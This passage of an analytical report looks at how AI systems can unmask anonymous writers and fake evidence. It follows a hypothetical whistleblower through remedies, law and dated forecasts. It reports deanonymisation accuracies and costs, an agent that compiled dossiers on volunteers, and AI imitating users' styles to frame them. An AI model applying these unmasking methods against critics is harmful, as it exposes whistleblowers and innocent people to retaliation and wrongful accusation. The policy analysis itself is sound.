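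An inspector doesn't need to trust the leaked copy. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates insulin pumps, and its inspectors can go to the factory and read the company's own test records. If those records show the wrong doses, it no longer matters whether Kestrel's pages would convince anyone. Forgery is much less of a threat to this route than to any other, because a forger would have to get the fake into the company's files. But the inspector still has to take the tip seriously enough to go, and AI makes it easy to send false tips. The agency would also need to make enough routine inspections that a visit wouldn't reveal that somebody had talked.

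Some agencies will deal with people whose names they don't know. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer, who knows the client's identity and passes on questions. The source has to give the agency their name only if they want to collect a reward. Similarly, a judge can examine evidence in private, though the accused in a criminal trial normally has the right to confront the witnesses.

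### Laws that limit the search

The law can also try to stop people from identifying sources, but it protects journalists' sources much better in some places than in others. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the First Amendment doesn't excuse reporters from testifying to a grand jury. Most American states have shield laws that give reporters some protection, but these don't bind federal prosecutors. A federal shield bill, the PRESS Act, passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. In 2025 the Justice Department withdrew a policy that had mostly kept prosecutors from seeking reporters' records.

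European law protects sources more strongly, and its leading case resembles Kestrel's. A source told Bill Goodwin, a reporter at *The Engineer*, about a company's financial troubles, and the company went to court to identify the source. English judges ordered Goodwin to name the source and fined him £5,000 when he refused. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the order had violated his freedom of expression.

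None of this stops a company from searching privately, and neither do the *Dendrite* rules. Limits on buying data come a little closer to doing so, since 爱范儿 reports that the AI agent that compiled dossiers on volunteers used paid lookup services as well as public pages. According to Platformer, California has launched a free tool that lets residents order registered data brokers to delete their data. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop American agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but it didn't become law. Deleting a broker's file removes addresses, phone numbers and relatives, but not Kestrel's conference talks and book reviews.

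EU data-protection law goes further because it also covers public posts. Anyone who collects them in bulk needs a legal justification, and information about political opinions has extra protection unless the person has clearly made it public. Several European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs from the web to build a face-search service. Clearview denied that European law applied to it and carried on. Regulators would find it even harder to catch a manager who pastes a forum post into a chatbot to identify its author.

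Because the search is so hard to detect, it may be better to regulate what happens after it. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive bans retaliation against whistleblowers, including those who reported anonymously and were identified later. If a whistleblower shows that they reported wrongdoing and then lost their job, the employer has to prove that it dismissed them for another reason. That would make it much riskier for the pump company to get a name from a chatbot and dismiss the engineer months later in a "reorganisation". In most cases, the protection depends on reporting through the proper channels first, so an engineer who went straight to a public forum might not have it.

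### How the remedies compare

The scores below run from 0 to 5. High scores are good for belief and readiness but bad for exposure. They are rough judgements about Kestrel's case, in which about 60 people could have opened a six-page document, and would differ for someone filming a protest.

| Remedy | Belief gained | Identity exposed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed photographs | 1: shows a real sheet of paper, not a true one | 1 with Apple's design, up to 4 with software that stores a name | 3: on some phones and cameras |
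| Watermarks on AI output | 1: catches careless forgers, and may taint honest sources | 1 | 4: required in the EU |
| Ring signature | 3: rules out outsiders | 2: confirms the list of suspects | 2: few people have published keys |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an email | 4: the company's own server signed it | 2: points to the recipients | 2: works, but needs skill and a suitable email |
| Personhood credential | 1: stops floods of fake accounts | 1: the issuer knows the person, not the posts | 1: little used |
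| Newsroom | 4: depends on the paper's reputation | 3: a reporter usually learns the name, and checking can leak it | 5 |
| Inspector | 5: reads the original records | 3: the visit shows that somebody talked | 4: if the agency acts on the tip |
| Legal limits on identification | 0 | Lowers exposure from the other routes, mostly in Europe | 2: hard to enforce against private searches |

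## What is likely to happen over the next five to ten years?

Most writers on AI and anonymous speech expect anonymity to become harder to keep. They disagree about who will be affected, how soon, and how much harm this will do.

### What commentators expect

Kelsey Piper made the most specific prediction in The Argument in April 2026, writing that anonymity won't last much longer for people who write a lot. She expected that "within a year or two" companies could find out who had written a detailed anonymous review of them on Glassdoor. Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, quotes a November article in which she describes a "total erosion" of anonymous writing online that is under way but incomplete.

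Prolific writers seem to be easier for AI to identify. In Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?*, the columnist Megan McArdle recounts giving Claude Opus 4.7 shorter and shorter passages of her unpublished work. It took 1,441 words of an old romance novel for the model to name her, but only 124 words of the eulogy she gave for her mother. Desai and colleagues found that frequent posters were also easier to identify on Reddit. Given one comment, Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind it 69 percent of the time if the user had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the past year. The figure was 13 percent for users with 1 to 50 posts and 2 percent for users with none. The model identified usernames, which may not lead to real names.

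Piper's prediction about Glassdoor looks too early, because most people who review an employer have published little. But an employer has a list of its staff, which could make reviewers easier to identify. When Desai's team gave the model a list of 3,672 people who might have written some anonymous peer reviews, its accuracy at identifying the reviewers rose from 55 to 76 percent.

Lermen and colleagues think practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users, and that platforms and users will have to rethink what they expect of a pseudonym. Paleka and colleagues, whose agent compiled dossiers on volunteers, warn that such tools could bring unprecedented power over speech while the law sets no limits on them. Latinoamerica21's *The end of anonymity* describes a similar fear from outside the United States and Europe, that a lack of limits could lead to "technological authoritarianism".

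In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) thinks governments already have the technology they need for AI surveillance and that only policy and budgets hold them back. In his imagined example, the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that spend months building believable posting histories and then join protesters' private chat groups. Agents match usernames to legally bought data and load the protesters' faces into recognition systems before anyone marches. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Ball that individual rights survive for now because of "the good fortune of incompetence".

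The science fiction writer David Brin expected surveillance to spread whatever the law said. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he argued that citizens should instead insist on being able to watch the powerful just as closely. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that information is more useful to people who already have power. A police officer can do far more with a driver's identity card than the driver can do with the officer's. Easy forgery creates another problem for Brin's proposal, because filming an officer restrains the officer only if other people will believe the film.

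Others expect people and institutions to cope. A reader commenting on Weinberg's article noted that philosophers can often already work out who wrote an "anonymous" journal submission, because the author has presented it at conferences or posted a draft. Reviewers often choose not to look because it would violate the spirit of the system. Such restraint may well preserve peer review in a small profession, but an employer looking for a leaker is not bound by a similar norm.

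Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* is more sceptical about the technology. It reports that the New York Times reporter John Carreyrou tried to identify the inventor of Bitcoin with computerised stylometry and got unsatisfactory results. He then compared vocabulary and spelling by hand and named the computer scientist Adam Back, who denies it. The article predates Desai's measurements and describes the evidence on chatbots as anecdotal. It still predicts that people will use the tools widely because they are quick and cheap, whether or not they are reliable.

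### What happened in comparable cases

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the one they are trying to predict. Four reference classes seem useful here, and they lead to different forecasts.

| Past cases | What happened | Did it last? | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance disclosures, mainly Snowden's in 2013 | People probably looked up sensitive subjects 5 to 10 percent less | Unclear, and it may have faded within a few years | A small drop in anonymous speech |
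| Real-name rules in South Korea and location labels on Weibo | Participation dipped in South Korea, and Weibo users criticised other provinces less | Participation largely recovered in South Korea | People with little at stake stop posting |
| Informer states, mainly East Germany | Trust in strangers and intention to vote fell | Yes, for more than a decade after the Stasi closed | Lasting damage where the state punishes people |
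| Photo editing | News organisations published some altered pictures and then made rules against them | The alarm mostly faded | Readers rely on publishers |

In countries with free courts, the closest precedent is the Snowden disclosures of 2013. Then, roughly as now, people learned about a new capability while the penalties for speaking stayed the same. Ball, who reported on the documents for the Guardian, says that after some initial outrage the world largely shrugged. But he also reports that the NSA had collected far more than it could analyse, and that when Congress asked what the programme had achieved, the agency could point only to catching one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. People may have shrugged because hardly anyone suffered any consequences. Language models can read material that the agency had to leave unread, so the effect is likely to be larger this time.

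Real-name rules are a weaker precedent. They applied to everybody on a known date, whereas a company can secretly use AI to identify a critic and may get the wrong person. AI could also affect different people. In South Korea the law mostly changed the behaviour of occasional posters. AI systems are better at identifying people who write constantly than occasional posters, so this time regular critics have more reason to stop.

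East Germany identified anonymous speakers and forged evidence, so it is the best match for a state that has both capabilities and no independent courts, but it is a poor guide to anywhere else.

Readers went on trusting news photographs after editing became easier, largely because agencies enforced rules against doctoring them. National Geographic moved two of the pyramids at Giza closer together to fit its cover in 1982, and Photoshop went on sale in 1990. In 2006 Reuters withdrew 920 pictures by a freelance photographer after bloggers noticed that he had added smoke to a view of Beirut. People who think the worry about fakes will pass usually cite photo editing, but this history should reassure newspapers more than it reassures Kestrel, since nobody enforces rules on anonymous accounts. Editing a picture also took some skill and a real photograph to start from.

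These cases suggest that anonymous public criticism will fall modestly in countries with enforceable speech rights, perhaps by 5 to 15 percent by 2031. That range is the author's judgement. The decline would be mainly among people who write a lot and could lose their jobs. In countries without such rights, the decline could be much larger and last longer, although it would be hard to measure where censors also delete posts.

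### Four outcomes

The evidence makes four outcomes plausible. They overlap, and one country could see several of them.

Critics might retreat into closed groups, most likely where public posts are easy to trace and encrypted messaging is legal and common. In countries with strong speech protections, employees would have more reason to do this than people who only criticise the government, because constitutional rights rarely bind private employers. In countries without such protections, many critics already use closed groups, but they may not be safe in them. These groups depend on trust between members, which the FBI and the Stasi both exploited with informers. If Ball is right about AI personas, a government could cheaply put an AI informer in every group it knows about.

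Institutions that vouch for sources might gain influence. This would require newspapers that can afford to check documents and courts that let them protect their sources. Kestrel would take the reports to a newsroom or a safety regulator instead of the forum. Sources are likely to make this shift for serious leaks in countries with speech protections. Elsewhere the government often controls the newspapers and the regulator, so sources would need a foreign or exiled outlet.

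Vouching can also leave less room for pseudonyms. Paul Rogerson announced that the Law Gazette, a British magazine for solicitors, would stop allowing anonymous comments from 1 June 2026, because unverified accounts were too easy to abuse and too hard to moderate. *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes* (2025) proposes stricter identification rules for accounts with greater reach. Small accounts would keep full pseudonymity, but platforms would have to hold the legal identity of anyone whose account passed a certain size. This is a reasonable response to mass forgery, but the platform would have to identify Kestrel just as the leak started to attract attention, and the pump company could then go to court for the name.

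Another possibility is that powerful people escape blame more often while their critics are punished more often. This happens when officials can dismiss evidence as fake and punish people without having to prove anything. It's the most likely outcome in countries without enforceable speech protections, and many of them are already partway there.

Where courts work, retaliation can be very expensive. Techdirt reports that in August 2026 eBay and three of its former executives agreed to pay nearly $49 million to Ina and David Steiner, who ran a small trade publication about the company, plus $7 million in charitable commitments. Executives annoyed by the couple's coverage had set off a harassment campaign against them in the late 2010s. The campaign left a lot of evidence, including security camera footage, yet the settlement still took years. An engineer whose contract isn't renewed in retaliation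 would have much less to show a court. Even good courts may do little to restrain intelligence agencies. Privacy International found that the UK exempts its own agencies from many of its AI rules.

Finally, people may adapt, and the total amount of anonymous speech may hardly change. Most anonymous posts are about films, illnesses or football, and nobody wants to punish the people who write them. Ball notes that London is full of cameras whose recordings no one watches. Writers can also protect themselves to some extent. When Desai and colleagues had a Gemini model rewrite some private peer reviews to hide their style, the success rate of two other tests in naming the reviewers fell from about 41 to 15 percent. Rewriting helped less with Reddit comments, where Opus 5.5 still named 10 percent of the accounts, down from 17.

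In countries with speech protections, the total number of anonymous posts will quite likely change little, but that total would be misleading because the posts that disappeared would tend to be the ones employers and officials most wanted to stop. In countries without protections, the total is most likely to stay about the same where pseudonyms have already stopped protecting anyone. The Chinese authorities could already get Weibo users' names, so AI adds less to their power over domestic critics than it would in a country where pseudonyms still work.

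In countries with enforceable protections, the likely outcome by 2031 is that the total number of leaks stays roughly steady, more of the serious ones go through newsrooms and regulators, and a few employees are punished on weak evidence. In other countries, there will probably be more punishment and more infiltrated groups.

### Eight predictions that can be checked

The probabilities below are the author's judgement rather than the output of a survey or statistical model, and they could easily be wrong by 15 percentage points. The deadline is 31 December 2031 unless a statement gives another date. The last column gives the development that would change each estimate most and what the estimate would then be.

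| Statement | Probability | What would move it most |
|---|---|---|
| Public records show that police or prosecutors in some country opened a criminal case because an AI system inferred who wrote an anonymous text | 60% | A product sold to police for this purpose: 80% |
| The same, for a text that only criticised a government or its officials | 30% | Much cheaper screening of whole platforms: 40% |
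| A court, official body or major news organisation documents that police or an employer arrested, charged or dismissed someone because AI wrongly named them as an author | 65% | A public unmasking website: 85% |
| US federal courts have a rule in force for evidence that one side says AI fabricated | 30% | A notorious verdict that relied on a fake: 50% |
| The EU or a G7 country has a law in force that specifically restricts using AI to identify anonymous writers | 20% | A public unmasking website: 35% |
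| By the end of 2028, a published test shows AI identifying the authors of at least half of a set of anonymous employer reviews, with nine in ten names correct and no access to company records | 10% | Models that recognise people who have published little: 30% |
| New iPhones sign ordinary photographs unless the owner turns this off | 30% | A legal requirement to sign genuine photographs: 75% |
| A study of real posts, with a comparison group, finds that anonymous criticism fell by at least 10 percent after news about AI unmasking | 20% | A public unmasking website: 35% |

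None of these events is publicly known to have happened by early December 2026, but some similar ones have. Moscow police used facial recognition to find a protester in 2019, and in January 2026 strangers harassed Steven Grove after Grok invented the lower half of a masked officer's face.

A Florida case from October 2026 comes closest to a prosecution that relied on AI to identify an anonymous writer. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told police about a Claude chat in which a woman had allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and that deputies arrested her at home. The company reported its own customer's conversation, so nobody needed to infer who had written it. A prosecution that did rely on AI identification may exist but be unreported.

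The author's 61 percent estimate for a criminal case is the product of three guesses: a 95 percent chance that some police force uses AI in this way by 2031, an 85 percent chance that this use then starts at least one case instead of just supporting one, and about a 75 percent chance that this then becomes public. The last guess is the weakest, because a detective who gets a name from a chatbot can subpoena the account's records and mention only those in court, and the defendant might never learn how the search began.

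Government lawyers are already using commercial software that estimates whether AI wrote a text, as Koebler (2026) describes in *The Department of Justice Is Using AI Detector Pangram Against Defense Attorneys*. Lawyers who are comfortable presenting this kind of analysis to a judge may soon be comfortable using similar analysis to identify the person who wrote a text.

The probability for a text that only criticises a government has to be lower, because every such case would also count towards the broader statement. The governments most likely to prosecute someone for criticism are the least likely to publish how they found the author, so that information would have to come from defence lawyers, exiled journalists or leaked files.

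A wrongful accusation is slightly more likely to come to light, since the victim has good reason to publicise it and the statement also covers employers. Investigators make this kind of mistake without AI. According to TechSpot's *A missing underscore in a username sent an innocent man to prison*, a man from Halifax, Canada, was cleared in 2026 after an investigative error put him in prison for a year and a half. AI systems also give malicious people new ways to cause such mistakes. Desai's team asked Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of particular Reddit users, then asked the same model who had written them. It named the imitated user at least once for 74 of the 166 accounts that it was familiar with and could identify from real comments. The team did not test whether the imitations would fool people or other models.

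The history of facial recognition suggests that documented cases may be slow to appear. American police had used the technology for well over a decade before the public learned, in 2020, that it had led to Robert Williams's wrongful arrest.

The estimate for the US evidence rule depends mostly on timing. The federal committee would have to publish its draft for comment by August 2029, because the comment period, three rounds of approval, Supreme Court review and a waiting period for Congress would take until 1 December 2031. The estimate combines a 45 percent chance that the committee publishes by August 2029 with a 70 percent chance that the draft then gets through the remaining steps on time, which makes about 30 percent. It covers only the US federal courts because courts elsewhere may already have their own rules.

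A law against AI unmasking also has a rough precedent. The public learned about Clearview AI's face-search service in January 2020, and the EU's ban on building such databases by indiscriminately copying faces from the web took effect in February 2025. If a similar law took as long after the ETH Zurich study of February 2026, it would take effect in early 2031, which could be just in time. But legislators found it easy to object to a company copying everybody's face. Several are more worried about what anonymous accounts do, and might prefer a rule like the tiered one. Data-protection law already covers some unmasking, so only a law that specifically mentions identifying authors counts towards the statement.

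The prediction about employer reviews is a way to test Piper's. A short review usually contains little beyond complaints that dozens of colleagues share, and the ETH Zurich method rarely identified film fans who had revealed that little. Somebody also has to run the test and publish the result, which lowers the probability further. An employer that used its own records might identify reviewers much more reliably without telling anyone.

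Apple may extend its signing mode to cheaper phones within a few years, as it often does with features from its more expensive models. Making that mode the default would be a larger step, because the phone would have to store a second copy of every picture for a while, which some owners wouldn't want.

The estimated probability of a measured fall in criticism is low, even though the author expects some fall. A decline of 5 to 15 percent could be smaller than the threshold, and there may be no single date to measure from. Researchers would need data from platforms that have become reluctant to share it.

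### What would change the picture most

A public website where anyone could paste in a post and get a name would probably have the largest effect. Few people have tried this capability, but a website would put it in the hands of angry neighbours, leading to more wrong accusations, more fear and more pressure for a law. Researchers could also compare what people posted before and after the site's launch. Ordinary chatbots already come close to offering this service. Desai and colleagues found that even the two models that refused most often did so for under 2 percent of the texts.

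Falling costs matter most to governments. The ETH Zurich researchers paid $1 to $4 a profile, so investigating ten million accounts would cost $10 million to $40 million, which a large state could afford but a city police force could not. Asking a model to name an author from a single text is much cheaper. Desai's team paid about $27 to have GPT-6.1 Sol check 1,000 documents for AI authorship. If naming an author costs about the same, ten million texts would cost around $270,000.

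The cheap method fails for people the model has no information about, but it can work on more people when the model reasons longer. For 19 Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 had only a little information about, its success rate rose from 8 percent at the lowest reasoning setting to 44 percent at the highest. If that holds for more accounts, cheaper reasoning would expose people who are fairly safe today.

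A legal ban on AI unmasking would mainly affect companies that have something to lose. A large employer would tell its managers to stop, and some would obey. The ban would have little effect on a foreign police force or a determined individual. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested whether two freely available models, running on the researchers' own machines with no internet access, could infer who wrote a text. No AI company could refuse such a request or even know about it. If every country in the EU and the G7 banned AI unmasking tomorrow, this report's estimate of the chance of a criminal case somewhere in the world would fall only from 60 to 55 percent.

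Wide adoption of provenance tools would affect trust in evidence more than the identification of anonymous speakers. If nearly all phones digitally signed their pictures, this report's estimate of the chance of a federal rule on fabricated evidence would fall to about 20 percent, because judges could settle more disputes by checking a signature.

Over ten years, the age of the text may matter more than any of these. Desai and colleagues point out that deleting old posts doesn't remove what existing models have already learned from them, and other people may keep copies. Someone who criticises an employer under a pseudonym in 2026 therefore also risks being identified by the models of 2036. The employer could well have lost interest by then, but a government that takes power in 2032 with a different view of loyalty might be interested, and it could search ten years of posts by people who had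 good reason, at the time, to think nobody would try to identify them.
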